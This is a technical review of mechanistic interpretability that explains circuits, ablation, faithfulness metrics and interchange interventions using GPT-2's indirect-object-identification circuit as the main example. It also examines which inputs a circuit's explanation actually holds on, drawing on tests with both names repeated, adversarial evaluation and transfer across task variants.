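# Defining and testing the inputs over which a mechanistic explanation holds

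## Circuits, ablation and faithfulness

A mechanistic explanation of a neural network describes which internal parts produce a behaviour and how. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability usually start with a discovery set, a narrow collection of inputs on which the behaviour appears cleanly. They use these inputs to find the responsible parts, then check the explanation on more inputs of the same kind. A network in ordinary use receives inputs of every kind, so this check leaves open which of them the explanation holds for.

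The most studied case concerns GPT-2 small, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) explained how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary", a task the paper calls indirect object identification (IOI). The paper's sentences came from 15 templates, each with two possible name orders, filled from a list of 100 first names and short lists of places and objects. Even without varying the places and objects, this gives nearly 300,000 sentences. But they all introduce two people, repeat one name and stop just before the other is due. GPT-2 small can also continue recipes, legal notices and stories about three people, which these sentences don't cover. Later researchers found that the explanation fails on some prompts quite close to the templates.

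### From a transformer to a circuit

GPT-2 small is a transformer, the type of network behind nearly all current language models. It splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a vector, a long list of numbers, for each token position. This running vector is the residual stream. At each layer the model's components read from the stream and add their output back to it. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, write the update at layer *i* as

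r⁽ⁱ⁾ = r⁽ⁱ⁻¹⁾ + a⁽ⁱ⁾ + m⁽ⁱ⁾,

where r is the residual stream, a is the output of the attention heads and m the output of the MLP block. An attention head moves information between positions: it gives weights to the current and earlier tokens ("attends" to them) and copies something from the ones with high weight. An MLP block, short for multilayer perceptron, transforms the vector at a single position. After the last layer the model converts the stream into logits, one score for each token in its vocabulary, and a higher logit means a more probable next token.

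Because the components are connected through the residual stream, one can draw the model as a graph, with heads and MLP blocks as nodes and an edge wherever one component takes another's output as input. A circuit is a subgraph that researchers claim produces a given behaviour. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) define a circuit operationally, as a sparse subgraph that recovers much of the model's performance on a task. They note that the subgraph found depends on how one draws the graph, selects the edges and scores the result.

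### The IOI circuit

A short algorithm suffices for the IOI task:

1. Find all the names in the sentence so far (Mary, John, John).
2. Discard any name that occurs twice (John).
3. Output the name that is left (Mary).

Wang and colleagues propose that 26 of the 144 attention heads in GPT-2 small carry out this algorithm, and they sort these 26 into seven classes.

| Class of heads | Number | Role in the example sentence |
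|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first and write a signal that the name is a repeat |
| Previous token | 2 | At "went", write that "John" came just before |
| Induction | 4 | At the second "John", attend to "went" and write a similar repeat signal |
| S-inhibition | 4 | At the final "to", read the repeat signal and lower the name movers' attention to "John" |
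| Name mover | 3 | At the final "to", attend mostly to "Mary" and copy it to the output |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Contribute mainly when the name movers are missing |

To test whether name movers copy whatever name they attend to, the researchers simulated each head attending perfectly to one name and checked whether that name was among the five tokens whose logits the head raised most. It was more than 95% of the time for each name mover, against less than 20% for an average head. They also separated two signals in the output of the S-inhibition heads, the identity of the repeated name and the position where it first appeared, by swapping in the heads' output from altered sentences. The model's preference for Mary over John was then roughly 2.31 × *position* + 0.99 × *identity*. Each variable is +1 when the signal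 is the original one and −1 when it points to the wrong name, and identity is 0 when the name is an unrelated one. Position therefore matters more than twice as much as identity. Both variables have a clear meaning only for a prompt with one repeated name, which suggests how much an explanation can depend on its discovery set.

The circuit leaves out the MLP blocks. Wang and colleagues did not intervene on them, although the model cannot do the task when all the MLP blocks after the first layer are removed. When the researchers disabled all three name movers at once, they were surprised to find that the preference for the right name fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

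### Ablation

To show that a circuit is enough for a behaviour, researchers have to run it without the rest of the model. They do this by ablation, running the model on an input while overwriting the output of every component outside the circuit. The choice of replacement value matters a good deal.

Zero ablation sets a component's output to 0. This is simple, but 0 is an arbitrary value, and later components may rely on the average output as a constant offset. Wang and colleagues found that zero ablation gave noisy results.

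Mean ablation replaces a component's output with its average over a reference set of inputs. The average keeps whatever is constant across the set and removes whatever varies. For IOI, the reference set consists of sentences from the same templates with three unrelated names, such as "When Gary and Nora went to the store, Naomi bought flowers for". Averaging over these sentences preserves the grammar and the fact that a name belongs in a given slot, but removes the particular names. Averaging over the IOI sentences themselves would have removed too little, because each contains a repeated name and the average would have preserved that fact.

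Resample ablation sets a component's output to its value on one other input, such as a three-name sentence. This also preserves the information that both inputs share.

Each type of ablation thus tests the circuit on a somewhat different task. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, show this in a tiny transformer whose algorithm is known because a compiler wrote it into the weights. At each position, the model computes the fraction of characters so far that are x's. One edge in the graph carries only the token positions, which are the same for every input. Under resample ablation the circuit doesn't need this edge, since the replacement value contains the same positions. Zero ablation removes the positions, so the circuit must include the edge. Both results are correct for the type of ablation used. In the IOI case, Miller and colleagues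 suggest zero ablation for someone who wants the circuit to include the mechanism that determines that a name comes next, and mean ablation for someone who takes that as given. The published circuit takes it as given. It explains why the model prefers Mary to John in a setting where some name is already due, and the reference set fixes that setting.

### The faithfulness score

Faithfulness is how closely an explanation, run in place of the full model, reproduces the full model's behavior. For IOI, this behavior is measured by the logit difference, which is the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated one. Over more than 100,000 sentences, the full model averages a logit difference of 3.56 and prefers the correct name 99.3% of the time. The circuit alone averages 0.46 less, so it recovers 87% of the full model's average logit difference.

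A plain percentage of this kind can flatter a circuit, because a model with everything ablated may still score above zero. Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, therefore subtract a baseline:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)).

Here m is the average of a performance measure, such as the logit difference. M is the full model, C is the circuit with everything outside it mean-ablated, and ∅ is the empty circuit, in which every component is mean-ablated. The empty circuit shows how well the model performs with general information about the task but none about the particular input.

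With invented values of m(M) = 4.0 and m(C) = 3.4, the plain ratio is 0.85. If the empty circuit scores 1.0, the normalized score is 2.4 / 3.0 = 0.80, which is close to the plain ratio. If the empty circuit scores 3.0, the normalized score falls to 0.4 / 1.0 = 0.40, because most of the circuit's score was present without it. A normalized score of 1 means that the circuit matches the model on average. The score can exceed 1, when the circuit favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, and it can be negative.

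High faithfulness does not show that the circuit contains everything the model uses. If a model computes the same answer along two separate routes, a circuit containing only one of them will still get a perfect score. Wang and colleagues tested for this by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the full model. If the circuit is complete, the two should still perform similarly. They did when heads were removed at random, but a search for combinations that would make them differ found some that left their logit differences as much as 3.09 apart, nearly as large as the intact model's logit difference.

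### Interchange interventions

The faithfulness score tests whether a set of components is enough, but not what those components compute. The three-step algorithm above is a claim about what they compute, and causal abstraction is a theory of when such a claim is true. In this theory, the network and the proposed algorithm are two causal models, one detailed and one simple, and the claim is true if changing a variable in the algorithm has the same effect as changing the corresponding part of the network.

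Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, introduce the method with a network that adds three numbers, x + y + z. The hypothesis is that it first computes x + y, stores the result at some internal location L, and then adds z. One test goes as follows:

1. Choose a base input, (1, 2, 3), and a source input, (4, 5, 6).
2. Work out what the algorithm predicts. With the source's partial sum in place of the base's, the output should be (4 + 5) + 3 = 12.
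3. Run the network on the source and save the value at L.
4. Run the network on the base, but overwrite L with the saved value.
5. Compare the network's output with 12.

Steps 3 and 4 make up an interchange intervention, which many papers call activation patching. It is informative because rival hypotheses predict different outputs. If L held only x, the output would be 4 + 2 + 3 = 9. If L held the finished sum, the output would be 15, and if the computation did not use L, the output would stay at 6.

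A single match could be luck. For the algorithm to be an exact abstraction of the network, the outputs must agree for every choice of base and source (and z needs a location that passes the same kind of test). With digits from 0 to 9 there are 1,000 possible inputs and so a million ordered pairs, which a computer can check in full. Nobody can do that for English sentences, and real networks seldom agree on every pair anyway. Researchers therefore report interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of interchange interventions whose outcome the explanation predicts correctly:

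IIA = (1/|D|) Σ 1[ N(b, L ← s) = A(b, V ← s) ].

The sum runs over the pairs of base b and source s in a dataset D. N is the network's output on b after the value at location L is replaced with its value from s, and A is the algorithm's output after the same swap in its variable V. The term 1[·] is 1 if the two outputs match and 0 otherwise.

In *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025) ran the three-number test on GPT-2 small. They fine-tuned the model until it summed three numbers, each from 1 to 10, without error, then searched each layer's residual stream for a part that behaved like x, x + y or another intermediate quantity. The three numbers were still separate up to layer 4, and the sum was complete by layer 11. In the layers between, x + y had a higher IIA than the other partial sums, but only a moderate one.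 Pîslar and colleagues conclude that these layers represent different quantities for different inputs. On that reading, the hypothesis "this layer holds x + y" is true of only some sums, and the IIA measures what proportion but doesn't identify which ones.

### Scores as averages over chosen inputs

Every score above also depends on a choice of inputs or interventions. Wang and colleagues define a circuit's performance as an expected value over sentences from their templates. Arora and colleagues, in one of the most recent uses of the normalized score, write both its numerator and its denominator as expectations over inputs x drawn from a dataset D. The general definition of IIA in *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) includes a probability distribution over interventions that the researcher has to supply. An input outside the chosen set has no weight in any of these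 formulas, so what the circuit does on that input can't change the score.

Held-out data are only a limited test of the inputs over which a circuit holds. Arora and colleagues found each of their circuits for subject–verb agreement on 300 pairs of sentences and tested it on 40 others with the same grammatical form, so the test can reveal that a circuit depends on particular words but not that it depends on the form. Marks and colleagues encountered the problem of dependence on particular words in the same task. Components in the early layers mostly handle specific tokens, and they saw no reason to expect those components to carry over to new words, so they measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards.

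An average can also hide large differences between sentences within the chosen set. When Miller and colleagues scored the IOI circuit one sentence at a time, the middle half of the scores spanned as much as 50 percentage points, and a few outliers reached tens of thousands of percent. The result also depends on whether the averaging comes before or after the division. Suppose the full model's logit differences on two sentences are 4 and 1, and the circuit gives 2 on both. Averaging first, as Wang and colleagues did to get their 87%, gives 2 / 2.5, or 80%. Dividing first gives 50% and 200%, which average 125%. The 80% looks respectable even though the circuit matches the model poorly on both sentences.

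Miller and colleagues also found consistently higher scores for one order of the two names than for the other, so the mix of orders in the test set changes the result even when the model and circuit stay the same. That may be tolerable for many scientific purposes, but Geiger and colleagues remark that safety might require a perfectly faithful interpretation on some domains of inputs and less on others. An interpretation can have an IIA of 0.99 and still fail on every intervention in such a domain if the domain makes up no more than 1% of the test.

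## What it means for an explanation to hold on a set of inputs

To say where an explanation holds, one has to compare it with the model one input at a time. Let M(x) be the model's output on input x, and let E(x) be the output of the explanation. For a circuit, E(x) comes from running the model on x with everything outside the circuit ablated. For an algorithm, such as the three steps for IOI, E(x) is the algorithm's answer. Choose a discrepancy d, which measures how far apart two outputs are, and a tolerance ε. The faithful domain is then

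F = { x : d(M(x), E(x)) ≤ ε }.

A claim that a circuit explains a behaviour usually implies a set of inputs over which the explanation holds, though papers seldom specify that set. "Faithful domain" isn't an established term for it in interpretability.

### Four choices behind the boundary

F depends on the choice of d and ε as well as on the model and the circuit. Suppose that on some IOI sentence the model's logit difference is 3.5 and the circuit's is 0.5, so both prefer the right name. If d records only whether the preferred names differ, the sentence is in F. If d is the gap between the two logit differences and ε is 1, the sentence is outside F, because the gap is 3. A stricter d compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens, usually by KL divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. Raising ε can only add inputs to F. With a large enough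 ε, every explanation holds on every input, so a claim that doesn't specify ε can't be wrong.

The choice of ablation matters as much. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) selected 12 neurons (single units inside MLP blocks) in the small language model Qwen3-0.6B, which had to choose between two cities in questions about capitals. Setting these neurons to zero (zero ablation) cut the right answer's lead over the wrong one by 27%, while zeroing 12 random neurons did almost nothing. Giving the selected neurons their values from other capital questions (resample ablation) also had almost no effect. If the circuit is the whole model except these 12 neurons, and we tolerate a loss of 10% of the lead, then a typical question lies outside F under zero ablation but inside it under resample ablation. Both results are correct, because the neurons carry a nearly constant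 signal that the answer depends on, which zeroing removes and resampling largely preserves. Yavuz found no sign that this signal distinguishes one capital from another.

The replacement value is one of six choices that Miller and colleagues list as defining an ablation. Others include whether to ablate components or the edges between them, and at which token positions. Miller and colleagues compared seven published works and found no two with the same combination of choices. On the IOI circuit, ablating edges gave much higher scores than ablating components, and ablating at every position gave lower scores than ablating at specific positions. The combination closest to the original hypothesis, edges at specific positions, had a median score well above 100%, which means the circuit usually favoured the right name more strongly than the full model did.

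The last of the four is the level of detail. Bayat Makou and colleagues ran the same circuits with only the edges that the discovery algorithm had selected, and then with every outgoing edge of any component that had at least one selected edge. The looser version raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points, so some inputs may count as explained only because the experimenter included edges that aren't part of the explanation. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, found a related weakness in coarse explanations. Circuits made of whole heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent within a task, but ablating another task's circuit did about as much damage as ablating the task's own. Circuits of single neurons were more specific and much less consistent. A coarse explanation that holds on many inputs may therefore tell us rather little about the task.

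A full label for the set would be F(d, ε, a, g), where a is the ablation and g is the level of detail. Because the set depends on all four, two papers that report different domains for "the same circuit" may not contradict each other.

### Neighbouring sets

The discovery set need not lie inside F, because most methods select a circuit for its average performance and so tolerate failures on individual prompts. F can also extend well beyond the discovery set. F can differ from the training distribution, the text from which the network learned, because a network may process an invented name just as it processes "Mary", or handle two common kinds of sentence through different mechanisms.

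The faithful domain F contains the inputs on which the explanation matches the model, whether or not the model is correct. GPT-2 small gives the wrong name a higher probability than the right one on 0.7% of IOI sentences. The three-step algorithm always returns the right name, so these sentences lie outside its faithful domain. A better explanation would reproduce the model's errors on them.

The stated domain is the set of inputs on which researchers claim the explanation holds, and it may be wider or narrower than F. If it is too wide, a test built on it will produce false acceptances. The name of a task is usually a poor stated domain. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) compares 136 pairs of variants within the same task, which differ, for example, in syntax or the number of people. It reports that a circuit found on one variant often fails on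 the other.

### Pairs of inputs and patched values

An interchange intervention involves two inputs, a base and a source, so a single input can't pass or fail it. *Bucketing the Good Apples* (2026) calls two inputs interchange-consistent if intervening on each of the algorithm's variables gives the result the algorithm predicts. One can then call a set of inputs faithful if all the pairs in it are consistent.

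Under this pairwise version, an explanation can hold on each of two sets of inputs but not on their union. Take the network that adds three digits, and suppose it stores x + y in one format when x is even and in another when x is odd. Swaps between two even-x inputs succeed, as do swaps between two odd-x inputs, but mixed swaps fail. Of the 1,000 possible inputs, 500 are of each kind, so half of all ordered pairs succeed. The IIA is therefore only 0.5, even though every input belongs to a set of 500 on which the explanation is perfect. Neither set is a better choice for *the* faithful domain, and their union is not faithful. With single inputs, by contrast, the union of two sets on which an explanation holds is always another such set.

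Interventions add a second domain, the values patched in. Let M(x; v) be the model's output on x when the experimenter patches the value v into the parts that the explanation describes, and let E(x; v) be the explanation's prediction. The claim then concerns pairs (x, v), and it can fail because v is unusual even when x is ordinary. In the capitals experiment, the selected neurons typically had values of about 2.5 in magnitude, which varied by about 0.12 between questions. Setting a neuron to zero therefore changed its value about twenty times as much as changing the question did. Although the questions were familiar, the network may never produce such values without intervention.

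Interchange interventions, by definition, use only values that the network reaches on some actual input. But they can combine values that no single input would produce together, for example when an experimenter patches one head from one sentence and another head from a different sentence. A statement of the domain should therefore specify which patches it covers as well as which inputs.

### Averages and small denominators

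*Certified Interventional Fidelity* (2026) also defines the comparison between model and explanation for each input and each intervention, and uses probability distributions only to average the scores. The average describes a distribution and doesn't specify a set of inputs.

The average discrepancy can still limit how many inputs lie outside F. If the average of d is δ, then by Markov's inequality at most a share δ/ε of the inputs has a discrepancy above ε. For example, if the average absolute gap between logit differences is 0.5, at most a quarter of the sentences have a gap above 2. The published shortfall of 0.46 for the IOI circuit gives no such bound because it is the difference between two averages, in which sentences where the circuit overshoots cancel sentences where it falls short. Miller and colleagues suspect that this cancelling makes the circuit's average look good, and they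 ask researchers to report the worst case as well.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that a patching experiment establishes an average effect over a set of prompts, which doesn't justify a claim about one particular prompt. They reviewed 186 claims in 50 interpretability papers and judged that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence. The papers often stated a finding from a single distribution as if it were general. Joshi and colleagues consider claims about single prompts largely unverifiable without further assumptions. That seems too pessimistic, at least for the definition of F. A network's weights don't change between runs, so one can run the same prompt with and without the ablation and compare the results. This comparison doesn't settle whether the ablation was the right one.

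Scores for single prompts have a problem of their own, which Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced to the division in the usual formula. They studied subject–verb agreement, among other tasks. Let Q_M be the change in the model's preference for singular verbs when the subject changes from plural to singular, and Q_E the same change for the circuit. Their measure of unfaithfulness is

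U = |1 − Q_E / Q_M| = |Q_M − Q_E| / |Q_M|.

If Q_M is close to zero, U can be very large even when the circuit and the model nearly agree. For example, if Q_M were 0.001 and Q_E were 0.021, they would differ by only 0.02, but U would be 20. For one real sentence, U was 0.27 with a circuit of 31 edges and rose to about 80 when the researchers allowed more edges. Extreme scores persisted even when they found a separate circuit for each sentence, so averaging over different sentences wasn't the main cause.

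Wu and colleagues conclude that the variation between prompts is largely benign. This is convincing for the outliers of tens of thousands of percent in the IOI scores, but less convincing for the 50-point spread in the middle half of those scores, because the model's logit difference on IOI sentences averages 3.56, so few denominators can be near zero.

Using the plain gap |Q_M − Q_E| without dividing by |Q_M| also causes a problem, because in the same experiments the gap tended to grow with |Q_M|. An absolute tolerance therefore tends to exclude prompts on which the behaviour is strongest, while a relative one tends to exclude prompts on which the model has hardly any preference. One could compromise by dividing by the larger of |Q_M| and a fixed minimum, but none of these papers tests that, and the minimum would be one more choice to report.

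### Explanations that hold too easily

If the circuit is the entire model, then E(x) = M(x) for every x, the discrepancy is always zero, and F contains every possible input, even though the explanation explains nothing. At the other extreme, the rule "always output Mary" holds perfectly on a set of one suitable sentence. The size of a faithful domain is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how simple the explanation is. Researchers have begun to measure how the share of inputs explained trades off against faithfulness.

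An explanation can be simple, make no errors, and still be wrong. Consider a network that copies input x₁ into a hidden unit h, copies h to the output, and ignores a second input, x₂. Suppose that only the inputs (0,0) and (1,1) ever occur. A false explanation, that x₂ sets h and h sets the output, gives the right values for h and the output on both inputs. Overwriting h doesn't distinguish it from the true explanation either. For example, if h is set to 1 on (0,0), both explanations predict an output of 1. The false explanation's faithful domain therefore includes every permitted input.

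The rival fails on (1,0), where it predicts 0 and the network outputs 1. Restricting the rival to inputs where x₁ = x₂ makes its predictions correct, but it is still wrong about which input determines the output. Changing x₁ while leaving x₂ alone distinguishes the two explanations, but this amounts to running the network on (1,0). Each value occurs in normal use but the combination doesn't, so whether the test is allowed depends on the domain of patched values.

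Similarly, the repeated name in the IOI templates is always the subject of the main clause. The rules "discard the repeated name" and "discard the subject of the main clause" therefore predict the same outputs on all of the nearly 300,000 sentences, so the outputs alone cannot show which rule the model follows. Wang and colleagues' evidence about what individual heads attend to favours the first rule.

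Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, discuss a theorem by Sutter and colleagues. It shows that if researchers may use any mapping, however convoluted, between an algorithm's variables and a network's activations, then under mild assumptions every large enough network that solves a task implements every algorithm that solves it. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept this as a minimal sense of "implements", but add that a good explanation should also predict what happens on new inputs, which an explanation based on a convoluted mapping is unlikely to do. Their example is a child who can tell whether two pairs of pictures show the same relation (both matching, or both different). If the child succeeds with shapes and faces but fails with arrows, the child's internal state represents sameness only within a limited domain. On this view,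 the domain is part of the explanation, and researchers need to try new inputs to test whether the explanation is good.

### Several circuits for one behaviour

Even without convoluted mappings, many explanations often fit the same set of inputs. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had only two hidden layers of three neurons, so they could test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced XOR perfectly, and the neurons in each could be interpreted as logic gates in more than 500 ways on average. They also started from two candidate algorithms and found 159 places in the network where one or the other fitted with an IIA of 1. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but adding gates beyond about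 four didn't reduce it further.

Large models can also contain very different circuits that perform the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, searched GPT-2 for indirect object identification (IOI) circuits with a penalty for reusing edges from circuits they had already found. Two of the circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 edges. Both preferred the right name on every test sentence with everything else in the model set to zero, yet they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges across the two.

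How much working circuits can differ depends on d. Chen and colleagues also used another search method with two different objectives. The least similar pair of circuits overlapped by 6% when the circuits only had to get the right name, and by 34% when they had to match the model's probabilities for the whole vocabulary. The choice of inputs also affects which circuits work. A circuit of three edges got 86.7% of IOI sentences right. Removing these edges from circuits already found cut average accuracy to 52.3%, close to chance, and searches that excluded those edges found no circuit with an accuracy above 80%. But when Chen and colleagues searched separately on each of the two name orders, they found working circuits without the three edges, so the edges looked indispensable only for the two orders together.

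Yavuz found that different groups of neurons can cause the same change in a model's answer. He gave three small models two-step riddles, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* through Simba to Scar, and patched in the activations of 12 neurons from a simpler question, in this case one about the film's main character. This usually changed the model's answer from the second step (Scar) to the first (Simba). In 17 of the 28 riddles where it did, either of two groups with no neurons in common could cause the change. This was more common when the model had been less confident in its original answer (13 of 15 riddles, against 4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the confidence cut-off after seeing some of the data.

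One reply is that different circuits need not be different mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits for a copying task from five models, using tokens of different frequency. The circuits looked specialized, but the edges found for only one frequency band also helped on the others. In all but the smallest model, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. To check that their procedure could detect a real difference, they applied it to small transformers trained to follow two different rules, and it did. They conclude that discovery algorithms pick more or less arbitrarily from a class of interchangeable subgraphs. The evidence is good for copying, and a smaller study of verb agreement adds some support, but the conclusion may well not apply to every pair of circuits that Chen and colleagues found.

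Méloux and colleagues discuss a more pragmatic reply, that uniqueness doesn't matter if an explanation lets people predict and control the model. They also consider stricter criteria, such as requiring a causal reason for leaving each component out.

The pragmatic reply is reasonable only for the inputs on which someone has checked the predictions. The faithful domain F is defined for a particular explanation, so two circuits that agree with the model on every IOI sentence built from the templates may have quite different faithful domains beyond them. Testing on the templates doesn't show which circuit holds on more inputs.

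### Stating a domain

Nobody can list F for a language model, so researchers have to describe the domain they claim more briefly. They most often use a template with lists of words to fill its slots. A template specifies exactly which sentences it covers and is easy to sample from, but it covers almost nothing that a user would type.

A logical condition, such as "the text mentions two people, names one of them twice, and stops where the other name should come next", is more general. People can understand and debate it, and in the two-input puzzle the condition x₁ = x₂ is enough. But the condition about names covers many sentences that nobody has tested, and someone has to decide what counts as a name or as a place where one should come next.

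Defining the inputs as a region of descriptor space replaces such judgments with measurements. One might record the length of the text, the number of names and the distance between repetitions, or use the model's internal activations, and then set limits on these. The measurements also show how far an input is inside or outside the boundary. Some methods can prove a guarantee for a whole region. However, two inputs may be close in the chosen measurements and still differ in whatever makes the explanation fail.

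Finally, one can label a sample of inputs by whether d(M(x), E(x)) ≤ ε and train a classifier to predict the label. The classifier can learn a boundary that nobody knows how to describe in words, but it makes errors and is itself reliable only on a limited set of inputs.

Wu and colleagues suggest defining a task as the set of inputs that engage the same circuit. The explanation would then fit its domain by construction. They admit that there is no principled way yet to tell which templates engage the same circuit, so the definition can't yet serve as a domain test.

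For the IOI circuit, the published results support roughly this statement:

The 26-head circuit has an average logit difference of 3.10 on sentences from the 15 IOI templates, with both name orders and names from the original list, compared with 3.56 for GPT-2 small. The test keeps all MLP blocks in place. It replaces the output of each head outside the circuit with that head's average output over three-name sentences from the same template, and does the same for circuit heads at positions where the circuit does not use them. The claim is about the average over the tested sentences, not about any individual sentence or text outside the templates.

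A claim about the faithful domain would need to go further, for instance: "Under the same ablation, the circuit's logit difference is within 1.0 of the model's on at least 90% of the sentences in each name order." Here 1.0 and 90% are placeholders. The real figures can't be derived from the published average, but anyone with the model and the templates could measure them. The two orders need separate figures because Miller and colleagues found lower scores for sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" than for those beginning with "When John and Mary".

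## How far published circuits hold beyond the prompts they came from

In every sentence built from the 15 IOI templates, one name occurs twice and the other once. The three-step algorithm depends on this because, if both names occurred twice, its second step would discard both and leave nothing to output. GPT-2 small performs reasonably well on sentences that repeat both names, so they are a good first test of how far the published explanation extends.

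### The IOI circuit with both names repeated

In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) wrote two variants of the usual prompt. The first, DoubleIO, inserts "Mary was happy" before John gives her the drink, so both names occur twice. The second, TripleIO, adds another sentence about Mary, so her name occurs three times. They ran the model and the unmodified circuit on 200 prompts of each kind.

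| Prompts | Circuit's logit difference | Model's logit difference | Circuit ÷ model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original IOI | 3.119 | 3.484 | 0.895 |
| DoubleIO | 2.722 | 2.118 | 1.285 |
| TripleIO | 3.174 | 1.227 | 2.586 |

The model becomes less certain with each extra mention of Mary. At the average logit difference, the model gives Mary 97% of the probability that the two names share on the original prompts, 89% on DoubleIO and 77% on TripleIO. The circuit gives Mary about 94% or more on all three. It does the new tasks better than the model, but it is a worse explanation of the model because it doesn't reproduce the model's drop in certainty.

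The circuit answers DoubleIO prompts correctly because of the ablation. In the full model, the duplicate token and induction heads work at every position, so on a DoubleIO prompt they can mark the second "Mary" as a repeat as well as the second "John". One of the S-inhibition heads then divides its attention between the two. The published circuit includes these duplicate token and induction heads only at the second "John", because no other position mattered much on the original prompts. To run the circuit, the experimenter replaces their output at all other positions with an average, which erases the signal that "Mary" is a repeat but keeps the signal about "John". The S-inhibition head then attends mainly to "John", so the name movers avoid "John" and the circuit favors "Mary".

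Nainani and colleagues call this "S2 Hacking", after S2, the label for the second occurrence of John's name. In the original prompts only John's name repeats, so the ablation has no evidence against Mary to remove. Testing on held-out sentences from the same templates therefore could not have exposed the problem.

Nainani and colleagues still conclude that the circuit generalizes surprisingly well. When they searched for new circuits on the two variants, they recovered every head of the old circuit, plus extra edges from the added words. Edge overlap with the old circuit was 92% for DoubleIO and 85% for TripleIO. This supports the coarse claim that the same heads take part in all three tasks. But the finer claim that these heads carry out the three-step algorithm fails on both variants, where the algorithm gives no answer and the model still favours Mary.

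### The worst sentences within a template

A circuit can also fail on exactly the kind of sentences it came from. *Adversarial Circuit Evaluation* (uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) looks for such failures in three published circuits. The first is the IOI circuit. The second is a "greater-than" circuit from the same model, which completes a phrase like "from the year 1732 to 17" with a later year. The third is a "docstring" circuit from a four-layer transformer, which predicts the next argument name in the description of a Python function.

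For each circuit they combined 1,000 task prompts with 1,000 patch prompts, the inputs that supply the replacement values in resample ablation. They computed the KL divergence between the model's and the circuit's next-token probabilities for all million pairs and studied the largest values. (They also derived how many samples such a search needs.)

For IOI, the divergence averaged 5.15 and reached 14.64. The worst pair was the task prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to" and a patch prompt in which Daniel gives someone a drink. The model's top prediction was "Tiffany", and the circuit's was "them".

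Six of the ten worst pairs involve a kiss or a necklace. Uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that some components outside the circuit are inactive in normal contexts and become active when a romantic object appears. They offer further evidence for this pattern, but the ten pairs support it only weakly, because they contain just six different task prompts, and one of these, about a kiss, occurs four times. The other four pairs all involve a basketball. In all ten, a man gives something to a woman, while the patch prompt contains only men's names. The patches may therefore carry over information about gender, though this is also a guess from ten cases.

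The choice of patch prompts had a large effect. In the tests that produced these circuits, an IOI patch prompt had the same object and place as the task prompt. When uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso restored that restriction, the average divergence for IOI fell from 5.15 to 0.59. The task prompts were of the same kind in both tests, so the drop came from the patched values. The three-step algorithm doesn't involve objects or places, so if it were the whole explanation, changing them in the patch prompt should have made little difference.

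Even with the milder patches, the worst divergence for IOI was more than 15 standard deviations above the average. It came from ordinary-looking sentences on which the circuit confidently repeated the giver's name or predicted a name from the patch prompt. The greater-than circuit did much better. Even with the harsher patches, its most likely answer matched the model's on all ten of its worst pairs.

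### Transfer between variants of a task

These results concern circuits that researchers had worked out by hand in two small models. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* covers four tasks and three models: GPT-2 small, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The tasks are IOI, addition, completing a repeated sequence, and entity binding, in which the model has to retrieve an item from a list, as in "The cup is in box A, the hat is in box B. Box A contains the".

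The researchers wrote 32 variants of these tasks and compared variants that differ in one respect, such as word order, the number of items or the position of the item in question. For each variant they estimated how much each edge in the model matters, averaged the estimates over 600 prompts and kept the top 5% of edges. They then measured each circuit's normalized faithfulness on 200 test prompts from its own variant and from the others.

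Let f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) be the faithfulness of variant i's circuit on variant j's test prompts. Transfer from i to j fails if

f(Cⱼ, Dⱼ) − f(Cᵢ, Dⱼ) > max(nᵢ, nⱼ).

The left side is how far the borrowed circuit falls short of the variant's own circuit on the same prompts. Each n is a noise floor, the amount a circuit's score on its own variant can change just from resampling the test prompts. The median n was 5.6 percentage points.

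| Task | Pairs that transfer both ways | One way only | Neither way |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 3 | 14 | 4 |
| Entity binding | 28 | 70 | 3 |
| Addition | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Sequence completion | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 43 | 86 | 7 |

Fewer than a third of the 136 pairs transfer in both directions. But 101 of the pairs come from entity binding, and nearly all of those are comparisons between lists of different lengths or between positions in the same list. The totals therefore reflect entity binding more than circuits in general.

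One of the largest drops occurred in Qwen. On questions about the last item in a list of eight, the circuit found on those questions scored 0.93, while the circuit found on first-item questions scored 0.27. (The paper's main text gives 0.93 as the first-item circuit's score on first-item questions, but the full table gives 0.80.) The first-item circuit still scored 0.68 on the seventh item, so most of the drop comes between the seventh and eighth items. Several circuits from other early positions show the same sudden drop, which suggests that Qwen processes the last item differently.

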